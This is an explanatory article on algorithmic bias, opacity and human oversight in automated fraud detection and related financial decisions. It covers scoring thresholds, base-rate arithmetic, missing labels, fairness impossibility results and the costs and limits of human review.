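# Bias, opacity and required human oversight in automated fraud checks and other high-stakes financial decisions

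## How automated fraud checks work, and the terms used

Automated fraud checks are computer systems that banks, payment firms, insurers and public agencies use to judge whether a payment, application or claim is likely to be fraudulent. Often the system also acts on that judgement before a person has reviewed it, for example by stopping a purchase, freezing an account, withholding an insurance payout or referring a benefit claim to an investigator. Critics worry about algorithmic bias, meaning a systematic difference in a model's errors or outcomes between groups of people (whether the difference is unjust or unlawful is a separate question). They also worry about opacity, meaning that staff, customers or supervisors cannot tell why a system reached its result. A common response to both worries is to require human oversight of the decisions. What that oversight can achieve depends on where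 in the process it takes place.

Banks first checked for fraud with fixed rules that worked like checklists, then added predictive models fitted to past transactions, maps of the links between people and accounts, and recently generative AI. *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI*, from Federal Reserve Financial Services, the arm of the US central bank that provides payment services to banks, describes today's practice as a hybrid of all four. The volume of payments makes some automation unavoidable. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, counted 47.8 billion card payments there in the second half of 2025, averaging about €39 each. At one minute per payment, checking them all by hand would take roughly a million full-time staff.

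### One payment and its two checks

Suppose a woman on holiday in Lisbon buys a €200 camera online and has it sent to her hotel. Her payment is legitimate but slightly unusual. It will usually pass two separate fraud checks, one by the bank that issued her card and one by the shop.

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes several layers in the bank's check. The system first confirms that the card is active, the balance covers the amount and the amount is within the limit. It then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, for instance to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. These rules use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. A payment that passes them is authorised.

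According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022), banks have about a hundred milliseconds to authorise a payment, and they tune this stage to avoid blocking genuine payments, which lets much fraud through. The bank therefore checks the payment again after authorisation, this time considering what the cardholder usually spends, how many payments she has made that day and where the last ones took place. A model uses these inputs to compute a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. High scores raise alerts, which investigators follow up.

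The shop has its own reason to check, because it loses the goods if the card is stolen. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, describe the system at a large online merchant where they ran experiments with fraud analysts. Its model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the model combines the trees' results into one score between 0 and 1000. A threshold is a score above or below which the system acts automatically. This system approves every payment that scores under 500, which is 82.1 per cent of them, and declines every payment that scores above 617, which is 3.2 per cent.

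Payments with scores from 500 to 617 fall in the review band, the middle range of scores that goes to a human analyst. By subtraction, the band holds 14.7 per cent of payments. The merchant's own rules also send analysts some payments outside the band. These make up 6.2 per cent of the transactions in the data set, which covers 231,362 payments from eight weeks in autumn 2019. If the 6.2 per cent is a share of all payments, analysts review about one in five payments in total.

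The analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the goods, the apparent location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may ring the customer. Escalation is much more likely to produce the right answer, but it takes far more time. If the camera order scores 560, an analyst may notice that the account is eight years old and approve it, but if it scores 620, the shop refuses it without human review.

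The choice of thresholds depends partly on money. To grade their analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues worked out what each kind of mistake costs the merchant. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, counting the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. A wrongly refused customer costs 0.8 times the value, because half the time she gives up on the purchase, and one time in ten she takes away future custom worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). With these weights and no analyst to ask, refusing a payment is cheaper than approving it once the chance of fraud passes 0.8/3.8, or about 21 per cent. The merchant's actual thresholds are not tied to these weights, but a shop that followed them would knowingly refuse payments just above that level, nearly four in five of which are honest. The calculation counts the customer's own inconvenience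 only to the extent that she shops elsewhere afterwards.

### Why most alerts are false

A false positive is a legitimate case treated as fraud. How common false positives look depends on what they are divided by, and the starting point is the base rate, the share of cases in a group that are fraudulent before any model is applied. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015 per cent. The rate was 0.068 per cent for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003 per cent for payments in person. These rates count only frauds that got past the checks, so the rate among attempted payments must be somewhat higher. The euro-area rate was similar in the first half of 2025, at 0.016 per cent, according to Central Bank of Cyprus figures reported in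 the Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026).

As an example, a hypothetical model checks a million remote payments, with fraud occurring at the 2024 rate. It catches 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 544 | 136 | 680 |
| Legitimate | 9,993 | 989,327 | 999,320 |
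| Total | 10,537 | 989,463 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all fraudulent cases that the system catches, here 544 of 680, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate cases that it flags as fraud, here 9,993 of 999,320, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, here 544 of 10,537, or 5.2 per cent. About 19 in 20 alerts are therefore false, even though the system correctly clears 99 per cent of legitimate payments, because there are some 1,470 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

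In symbols, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At the base rate for in-person payments, the same model's precision drops from 5.2 per cent to about 0.24 per cent. For half the alerts on remote payments to be true, the model could flag no more than about one honest payment in 1,800. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a useless guide here because a system that flagged nothing would be right 99.93 per cent of the time, more often than the model in the table. Some practitioners use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which in this table is 95 per cent, instead of the share of honest payments flagged, which is 1 per cent. Published figures therefore need checking for which denominator they use.

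At the online merchant, 15 per cent of the payments that analysts review are fraudulent. This is far higher than the base rate because the model has already removed the payments it scores as clearly legitimate or clearly fraudulent. Even so, 85 of every 100 people whose orders are reviewed have done nothing wrong.

### Where the labels come from

Training a model of this kind starts with past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Software searches for combinations of inputs that separate the two, and the finished model scores new payments by their similarity to past ones. The scores therefore depend on the labels, which come from two sources. Investigators phone cardholders about alerts and record a verdict, which the Fraud Detection Handbook calls feedback. Customers also dispute charges they do not recognise.

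Fraud can take days or weeks to confirm. In a real system Nguyen and colleagues measured, the bank had blocked only 1 per cent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, and some cardholders reported a fraud only weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the gap between a decision and its true label. A firm that suspects its model has gone wrong may wait six months or longer for confirmation, and fraudsters use that time to change their methods while still looking statistically like honest customers.

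Other labels never arrive. If a payment raises no alert, the bank learns that it was fraudulent only if the customer notices, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their statements. The problem is worse for refused payments. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats the missing labels for rejected cases as a source of bias in any estimate of a model's performance. When the shop automatically declines the woman in Lisbon, no camera ships, no dispute can follow, and nothing in the records shows that she was honest. Automatic false positives therefore leave less trace than any other error a fraud check makes. Investigators supply few of the missing labels because they mainly examine payments that the current model already flags.

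Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that any guarantee about today's errors needs an assumption from outside the data about how fast fraud changes. The proof concerns payments that a system has approved or blocked today and whose labels have not come in. Those decisions could all be right or all be wrong, and everything the firm has observed would be the same either way, so no calculation on the observed data can distinguish the two cases.

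Deng proposes that analysts check a random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise handle alone, wait for the true labels, and add an allowance for the age of that evidence. The firm then automates only the score ranges where the error rate, with this allowance, stays under its limit, and people review everything else. The checks themselves take up analyst time, which automation was meant to save. On three public data sets, with simulated checks and assuming that fraud patterns did not change, the method automated between 67 and 84 per cent of cases. Total review work, including the checks, came to between 24 and 46 per cent of the caseload, well above the share of cases that were not automated.

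### Three sources of opacity

Some opacity comes from complexity. Anyone can read and dispute a rule that raises the score when a card's previous payment was on another continent less than an hour earlier. A random forest applies hundreds or thousands of such tests at once, and the Fraud Detection Handbook says investigators can neither interpret such a model nor adjust it by hand. Even the engineers who built the forest, with full access to it, have the same difficulty. The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a result that a separate method produces afterward, most often as a list of the inputs that influenced the result most.

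Trade secrecy is a different obstacle, because a company may treat its model as commercial property and not let outsiders inspect it, even if the model is simple. A bank that buys its scores from a supplier can be one of these outsiders. Similar secrecy affects research. For example, Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the merchant's name so that they could discuss their results in detail.

Companies also withhold the reasons for a decline to avoid helping fraudsters. A thief who learned that the delivery address had pushed his score over 617 would use another address next time. Stripe, a payment processor, therefore tells merchants to give customers no further detail when it declines a payment as suspected fraud, and to show the same message as for any ordinary decline. The woman in Lisbon sees that message too, so she can't tell whether her payment was declined for suspected fraud or because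 of a technical fault.

Each kind of opacity has a different remedy. A simpler model, or a good explanation of a complicated one, addresses complexity. Contracts and laws that give auditors access address trade secrecy. A firm can justify keeping its methods from the public to hide them from fraudsters, but that is no reason to keep them from a supervisor who is bound to confidentiality.

### Case review, system oversight and appeal

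Human oversight covers several activities, and arguments about it often go wrong because people have different ones in mind. In case review, a person decides an individual case before the decision takes effect. In system oversight, people test, monitor, change or switch off the model as a whole. In an appeal, someone reconsiders a decision after it has taken effect, at the request of the person affected.

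The merchant's analysts do case review only for payments in the review band and those that special rules send them. A customer who scores above 617 normally gets no case review, and data protection law may class her automatic refusal as a solely automated decision if its effects are serious enough. She can appeal only if she guesses what happened and knows whom to ask. Otherwise she depends on system oversight, which means somebody has to notice that the model refuses too many travellers and then raise the threshold or retrain the model. Refused payments produce few labels, so that person would have to look for the problem deliberately.

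In a bank, the activities overlap. Investigators check alerts, which is case review, and they also write the blocking and scoring rules, which is close to system oversight. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes banks blocking a suspected card immediately. If the bank calls the customer before blocking her card, the call is case review, but if it has already blocked the card, she is in effect appealing and has to show that the payments were hers.

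At five minutes an alert, staff would need about 880 hours to review the 10,537 alerts in the table, and would spend about 830 of those hours on honest customers. The Handbook notes that investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start to ignore them when too many prove false. *FAA Framework* (2025) lists this alert fatigue among the main difficulties of fraud investigation and proposes that a language model do most of the investigating. An analyst who then signs off the result is reviewing the language model's reasoning about another system's score, so it is unclear how much the analyst still reviews the case itself.

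### Other decisions of the same kind

Card payments are the best documented case, and most mistakes in them are small and quickly corrected. The same scores, thresholds and referrals are used for decisions where mistakes are often large and slow to correct. The comparison below is rough, and practice varies by country and firm.

| Decision | At stake for the person | Speed | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
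| Card payment | A purchase, sometimes use of the card | Milliseconds, with later checks over days | Usually easy: another card, or a call to the bank |
| Credit application | A loan or a home, and the price of borrowing | Seconds to weeks | Possible, though the chance to buy may have gone |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Access to a bank account | Days to months | Slow, and the bank may be unable to give reasons |
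| Insurance claim | Money to recover from a loss | Days to months | By complaint or in court, while the claimant carries the cost |
| Benefit-fraud check | Basic income, repayment demands, penalties | Weeks to years | Often very slow; debts can build up meanwhile |

Speed is the strongest practical reason to leave people out of these decisions, but it applies fully only to the first row of the table, because nobody can review a payment in a hundred milliseconds. A benefit agency that takes weeks to decide a claim has time for a person to read the file, so if no one reads it, the reason is cost.

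A missed fraud can also be hard to undo. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore around 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers (payments sent directly from their accounts) in 2024, against 38 per cent of the losses from card fraud. The average fraudulent transfer was worth €2,155, against €76 for a fraudulent card payment, and most transfer fraud involved tricking the account holder into sending the money. A bank that holds up a suspicious transfer may therefore be protecting the customer it inconveniences, which gives it a stronger justification for a false positive than a merchant has.

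The label problem also occurs in each of these settings. A lender waits months to see whether a borrower defaults and never finds out how a refused applicant would have repaid. A bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering may hear nothing back. In many countries the law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so the only person who could correct a mistake doesn't know one was made.

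## Why errors fall unequally on different groups

A fraud check can fail a group of customers by blocking their honest payments more often than other people's, or by missing more of the fraud committed against them. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common fairness measures by these two kinds of failure. Gaps between groups in false positive rate or precision point to unequal service, and gaps in recall point to unequal protection. A loan applicant clearly wants approval, but a declined card payment harms an honest cardholder and protects a defrauded one. Whether a higher decline rate is good or bad for a group therefore depends on both effects.

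The meaning of a high base rate of fraud in a group also depends on who commits the fraud. In card fraud the cardholder is usually the victim, so a high rate means that thieves target the group's members. In benefit fraud the claimant is the suspect, so a high rate seems to reflect on the group's honesty. The arithmetic below is the same in both cases.

### Different base rates produce unequal errors

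Suppose groups A and B each make 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent in A (0.1 per cent) and 200 in B (0.2 per cent). In each group, a model catches 80 per cent of the frauds and 10 per cent of its alerts are correct, so it seems to treat the groups alike.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it cannot do so in every respect. Take a group of *N* payments with base rate *b* and recall *r*. The system catches *rbN* frauds. If a share *q* of its alerts is right (the precision), every true alert comes with (1 − *q*)/*q* false ones, so there are *rbN*(1 − *q*)/*q* false alerts. Dividing by the (1 − *b*)*N* legitimate payments gives the false positive rate:

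*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *r*

This is the precision formula from the previous section, solved for *f*, and it holds for any system that sorts cases into flagged and unflagged. If *q* and *r* are the same in two groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too. In group A, the model catches 80 frauds and raises 720 false alerts, a false positive rate of 0.72 per cent. In group B, it catches 160 frauds and raises 1,440 false alerts, a rate of 1.44 per cent, so an honest customer in B is twice as likely to be flagged.

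The firm can try to close that gap, but something else then has to give.

| | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 10% | 0.72% | 20 | 720 |
| Group B, same recall and precision as A | 80% | 10% | 1.44% | 40 | 1,440 |
| Group B, same recall and false positive rate | 80% | 18% | 0.72% | 40 | 719 |
| Group B, same precision and false positive rate | 40% | 10% | 0.72% | 120 | 719 |

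Moving B's threshold will not produce the third row, which looks best for B. Halving the false alerts without losing recall requires a model that separates fraud from honest payments in B better than before. In the fourth row, customers in B face fewer false alerts, but the model misses 60 per cent of the frauds against them instead of 20 per cent.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Equalising false positive rates while keeping high-risk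 ratings equally accurate would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let that accuracy differ between groups.

An auditor can also use the identity to judge how much of a gap base rates can explain. At equal precision and recall, B's false positive rate should be almost exactly twice A's. If it is five times as high, base rates explain only part of the difference, and the model must also be less precise in B or catch a larger share of B's fraud.

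Kamalaruban and colleagues divide the gap between two groups' error rates by the larger rate, because a small raw gap can be a large relative one. They treat a difference of 0.05 as significant bias. The raw gap here is 0.72 percentage points, or about 0.007, which is well below that threshold, but the adjusted gap is 0.5, ten times the threshold. Errors also add up for individual customers. If errors were independent, about 51 per cent of honest customers in group A would have at least one of every 100 payments wrongly flagged, compared with 77 per cent in group B. In practice, errors probably cluster on the same people.

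### What the impossibility theorem proves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for three things:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent should be fraudulent in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: honest people should have the same average score in each group.
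- Balance for the positive class: fraudsters should have the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

Groups A and B can illustrate the proof. Let *x* be the average score of honest payments and *y* the average score of fraudulent ones. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of frauds, so 99,900*x* + 100*y* = 100 for A and 99,800*x* + 200*y* = 200 for B. Dividing the first equation by 100 and the second by 200 gives 999*x* + *y* = 1 and 499*x* + *y* = 1. Both can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every honest payment must score zero and every fraud must score one. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect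 prediction.

The theorem does not prove that fairness is impossible or that complaints about biased models are confused, though people sometimes cite it as proof of these claims. A firm can meet some of the conditions and drop another. The theorem does not determine which one to drop, and the paper that proves it recommends none. Because the theorem takes the outcomes in the data as given, it cannot show whether the base rates are real. It also applies to any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a committee of experienced investigators, so replacing the model with people does not avoid the problem.

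The choice of fairness measure has to depend on what the decision does to people. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. By that reasoning, a bank should worry first about false positive rates when it freezes accounts automatically and about calibration when it passes scores to analysts, but many firms use the same score for both.

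The same work includes a simulation of 20,000 people in two equal groups with calibrated scores. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer missed cases. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 made the false positive rates equal, at 26.9 per cent, but only by wrongly flagging more people in that group.

### Unequal errors when fraud is equally common

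Groups can also face different error rates even when their base rates are identical. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from online bank-account applications. Fraudsters often pose as older people, who have larger credit lines, and sign up with fake e-mail addresses. A feature that estimates whether an address is fake will therefore identify fraud better among applicants who claim to be older. The model is more accurate for one age group because its inputs carry more information about that group.

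That advantage may not last. Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features to a real data set to make fraud easy to spot in one group. They then made those features useless in the test period, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied on them and neglected weaker signals, and ended up less accurate and less fair than models trained without the added features. A good fairness result before launch therefore does not guarantee one afterwards.

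Systems that flag people for matching a profile also expose some groups to more false alerts than others. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census data to compare how many attributes people in different groups match on average. Asian-Pacific Islander men, the most exposed group, averaged 3.68 matches, and black women, the least exposed, averaged 1.49. With an alert at three matches, the first group had 4.1 times as many false alerts as the second. At seven matches it had 107 times as many. Raising the threshold, the usual answer to too many false alerts, reduces them for everyone, and the first group's rate fell from 70 to 8 per cent, but the people still flagged come increasingly from that group.

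### When recorded fraud reflects who was checked

All of this assumes that the base rates are known. Suppose a benefit agency receives 10,000 claims from each of two districts, and 2 per cent are fraudulent in both. It investigates 500 randomly chosen claims in the first district and 1,000 in the second. Investigators who make no mistakes find 10 frauds in the first and 20 in the second. Recorded fraud is then 0.1 per cent of all claims in the first district and 0.2 per cent in the second, the same as the base rates of groups A and B. A model trained on these records would score the second district as twice as risky, although fraud is equally common in both.

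The agency could divide by the number of claims investigated, which gives 2 per cent in both districts. That works only if investigators choose cases the same way in each. Another remedy is to treat uninvestigated claims as unlabelled rather than honest and estimate the share of frauds that went unrecorded, as *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) does. This method assumes that the share is the same for every case, so it cannot correct for uneven checking like that in the example, where the agency misses 95 per cent of frauds in one district and 90 per cent in the other.

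The gap can grow if past records determine where checks happen next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer each day to one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds it to that area's record, which makes the next visit there more likely. When crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and on luck, and the records never come to reflect the equal rates. When the true rates are 10 per cent in the first area and 11 per cent in the second, every visit eventually goes to the second.

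Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports carry half the weight in the records, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the 10 per cent area 46 per cent of visits, close to its 48 per cent share of the crime. If they carry only 5 per cent, its share of visits falls to 29 per cent. Cardholders report fraud on their own cards, but hardly anyone involved in benefit fraud reports it, so the loop should be more dangerous in benefit checks than in card payments. The model uses only counts, whereas a real agency scores individual claims on many inputs. Complete lock-in is therefore unlikely, but the error would still run in the same direction. Ensign and colleagues also show that correcting the records before each update lets the system learn the true rates.

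Records can also make a group look safer than it is. If cardholders who rarely read their statements are concentrated in one group, more of that group's fraud goes unreported, its recorded fraud rate falls and the model gives it less protection. Chouldechova raises a similar doubt about her own data. American police had solved only 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants she counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being arrested.

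### Why a blocked payment teaches the model so little

A refused payment leaves no record of whether the customer was honest. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), of the travel site Booking.com, conclude in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that a blocked payment is only suspected fraud and that firms should not treat it as a labelled case.

Pombal and colleagues say that firms commonly feed past refusals into the next model as confirmed frauds. They simulated the effect using more than 500,000 applications to a large bank, of which about 1 per cent were fraudulent. They retrained the model each month, counting earlier refusals as fraud, and set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5 per cent. Measured against the true labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8 per cent to 30 per cent, while the rate for younger applicants ended at 15 per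 cent. A bank using only its own records would not have seen these error rates, because it would have counted the wrongly refused applicants as frauds.

Setting a separate threshold for each group equalized their apparent false positive rates, but the real rates still diverged. Dropping old training data brought the apparent and real rates closer together but widened the gap between the groups. The simulation used one bank's data. It also counted every refusal as fraud, so a firm that investigates some of its refusals should do better.

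If a model always refuses a certain kind of customer, there is no outcome data for those customers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the model's predictions about them are then extrapolated from other people.

The direct remedy is a control group, in which the firm approves a small random share of payments whatever their score. Tax and colleagues say that this gives unbiased labels at a high cost, because the firm knowingly lets some fraud through. A small sample may also provide little evidence about small groups. The online merchant in the previous section automatically declined about 7,400 of the 231,362 payments in its data set. If it had let one in 50 of those through, it would have gained about 148 labels. A minority making up a tenth of those customers would have supplied about 15, too few to tell a fair model from an unfair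 one. Tax and colleagues suggest favouring payments where a mistake would be cheap or the model is most uncertain, which reduces the cost but means that the sample is no longer simply random. The random checks that Deng proposes for automated decisions would also cover too few cases from small groups.

### Proxies, and why deleting a characteristic may not help

A model may still treat groups differently after ethnicity, sex or age is removed from its inputs, because other inputs are often proxies that carry information about the missing characteristic. Postcodes are the standard example. When US regulators look for discrimination in lending, they use addresses to help estimate people's ethnicity if nobody has recorded it. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) applies a version of this method to fraud models, using billing postcodes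 and census data. If an auditor can infer ethnicity from a postcode, a model can respond to the same pattern, even if nobody intended it to.

Some useful inputs are not proxies. On one public set of online card payments, the same study found no significant differences between estimated ethnic groups in how much weight the model placed on its ten most important inputs, such as how quickly payments follow one another and which device the buyer uses. This evidence is limited because the ethnic groups were estimated from neighbourhood averages, and because a model can give an input equal weight in two groups and still make more mistakes in one of them.

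In the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, the scoring rule does not use group membership, but groups still get different results because their members tend to have different inputs. Kamalaruban and colleagues saw this in practice when they removed gender from models trained on synthetic payments and the bias did not shrink.

Deleting a characteristic such as age from the data can even make matters worse. Suppose a bank refuses any application with a fraud risk above 20 per cent. In this invented example, 100 applicants who claim to be older have fake-looking e-mail addresses, and 50 of them are fraudsters. Among those who claim to be younger, 300 have such addresses and 50 are fraudsters, because honest young people often have odd addresses. A model that uses age puts the risk at 50 per cent for the older group and 17 per cent for the younger, so the bank refuses only the older group. A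 model without age puts the risk at 25 per cent for all 400, so the bank refuses them all, including 250 honest young people. This also stops the 50 fraudsters in the younger group who would otherwise be accepted. Whether a bank may lawfully use age like this is a separate question.

Tax and colleagues point out that firms that do not collect protected characteristics cannot calculate error rates by group or use corrections that depend on knowing the group. If a firm does adjust for a characteristic, a fraudster may fake it. For example, someone who learns that the system is more lenient towards customers from a certain country can use software to make their connection appear to come from there.

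### How a reviewer can undo a fair recommendation

A model may pass every test a firm sets and still contribute to unfair decisions. Suppose it flags 10 per cent of customers in each of two groups, and a reviewer clears half of those flagged in the first group and a fifth in the second. The firm then blocks 5 per cent of customers in the first group and 8 per cent in the second.

The different clearance rates do not prove that the reviewer is biased. If more of the flags in the first group were false, she should clear more of them. In the third row of the table above, a perfect reviewer would clear 90 per cent of group A's alerts and 82 per cent of group B's. The result is unfair if flagged customers in both groups were equally likely to be honest but she cleared one group's alerts more often.

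Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call it selective compliance when a person follows a model's advice in some cases and ignores it in others. They ask which models cannot make decisions less fair than the person's own, whichever advice the person follows. For example, a reviewer working without a model might approve 90 per cent of honest customers in group 1 and 80 per cent in group 2, a gap of 10 points. A model that would approve 85 per cent of honest customers in each group cannot widen this gap. If she follows it only for group 1, the rates are 85 and 80 per cent, and if she follows it only for group 2, they are 90 and 85. A model that would approve 95 per cent in each group also treats the groups equally, but if she follows it only for group 1, the rates become 95 and 80 per cent and the gap grows to 15 points.

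Ge and colleagues prove the general rule that, for every type of case, the model must be at least as favourable to the worse-off group as the reviewer would be, and no more favourable to the better-off group. The model's own gap between the groups must also be no larger than the reviewer's. These conditions can reduce accuracy, because the model may have to hold back correct advice that would help the better-off group. In some situations, no model can be fair on its own, safe under selective compliance and more accurate than the reviewer all at once. If the reviewer is already perfectly even-handed, the only advice certain to do no harm is a copy of her own decisions, which doesn't help her.

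The idea was tested on sentencing records from Virginia, where judges had been more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In a simulation of 170 judges, a model that was fair on its own improved fairness on average but made 14 per cent of the judges less fair. A model built to the proposed rule made only two judges less fair, and only slightly. The simulation assumes that judges would respond to new advice in the same way as they did to the old.

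To apply the rule, a firm has to know how its reviewers decide without the model. Ge and colleagues could estimate this from sentences judges passed before Virginia introduced its risk scores. A payment firm whose analysts have always seen a fraud score has no such records and would have to run a trial in which they decide without one.

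## The arguments for requiring human oversight, and the objections

A human reviewer can make a fair model's decisions less fair, so a rule that always requires human review needs a justification. Lawyers, regulators and researchers offer several, and these support different kinds of oversight. For example, a good argument for letting refused customers appeal may not support checking every payment beforehand.

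### People notice what the model cannot

The most common argument concerns accuracy:

1. A fraud model has only its inputs and the patterns in past cases to go on.
2. Some cases depend on other facts, such as a holiday, a hospital stay or a clerical mistake.
3. A person can find out these facts and judge what they mean.
4. Therefore a person should review a case before the firm acts on the model's result.

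Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give this as one of three reasons for oversight that bear on fairness, citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a benefit claim where income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The system should detect that the case does not fit its criteria and pass it to a person.

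The best-known critic is Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers overrule good recommendations and fail to correct bad ones. According to Corrêa and colleagues, this happens because reviewers rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it.

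In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty. A firm automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. If the operator could reliably judge that work, the firm would have had less reason to automate the task.

Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, thinks this goes too far. His *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) cites a study of a real workplace in which staff overruled many erroneous scores. Bainbridge's problem is also worst when the reviewer has the same information as the model. An analyst who phones the cardholder to ask whether she is in Lisbon learns something the model did not have. The accuracy argument is therefore much stronger when reviewers gather new facts, which takes longer, than when they only reread the model's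 inputs.

### What review costs in hours and delay

Suppose a payment processor handles 10 million payments a day, and reviewing 1,000 of them takes 22 hours. Reviewing every payment would take 220,000 hours a day, or about 31,400 analysts each reviewing for seven hours. Reviewing only the 0.5 per cent that a model flags, or 50,000 payments, would take 1,100 hours, or about 157 analysts. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio of 200 to one depends only on the share flagged.

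People who review only flagged payments can reduce false positives, but they never see the frauds that the model missed. If the model flags 80 per cent of frauds, even perfect reviewers will catch only 80 per cent, and reviewers who release some frauds by mistake will catch fewer.

A staff shortage makes the reviews worse. If the processor employs 100 analysts, they can finish about 31,800 reviews in their 700 hours a day, which leaves 18,200 undone. To clear the queue, they would have to cut each review to about 50 seconds. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a notice from the Ford School, his university's public policy school, quotes Green making the same point about Google's bans on Gmail accounts, that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

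Fraud victims also lose money if the firm has to wait for a reviewer before it blocks anything. Suppose a thief makes a €76 payment every ten minutes and an alert waits two hours for review. Waiting costs €912 if the alert is true, or about €46 per alert on average if one alert in 20 is true. The firm does better to block the card at once and review it within two hours, unless a two-hour block costs an honest customer more than about €48. It probably costs most shoppers less than that, though it could cost more for a traveller at a hotel desk with no other card. Blocking first is therefore easy to defend for card payments, but it is hard to defend for basic income because the harm is far greater when a family's benefits stop for weeks.

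Instant bank transfers in euros leave no time for a person to review them first. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, the payee's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, and a 79.2-second review takes nearly eight times as long. An automatic check has to release or refuse the transfer, and people can intervene only afterwards, when a thief may already have moved the money. Customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers, so a strict rule that people must approve every refusal would mainly hurt the people it was meant to protect.

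### People correct bias

Another argument is that a model may make more mistakes about some groups than others, and that a person should have the last word because a person can recognise unfair treatment. Corrêa and colleagues read the EU's AI Act this way, because it requires oversight of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. They also describe how EU police officers review the results of software that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals, partly on the theory that officers can offset the software's bias.

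A reviewer who handles one case at a time is badly placed to do this. In the earlier example of groups A and B, an analyst finds that nine alerts in ten are false in each group, so the model appears to treat them equally. She cannot tell that it flags honest customers in B twice as often, because calculating that rate requires the number of honest customers it did not flag. She also cannot help a group whose fraud the model misses, since those cases never reach her.

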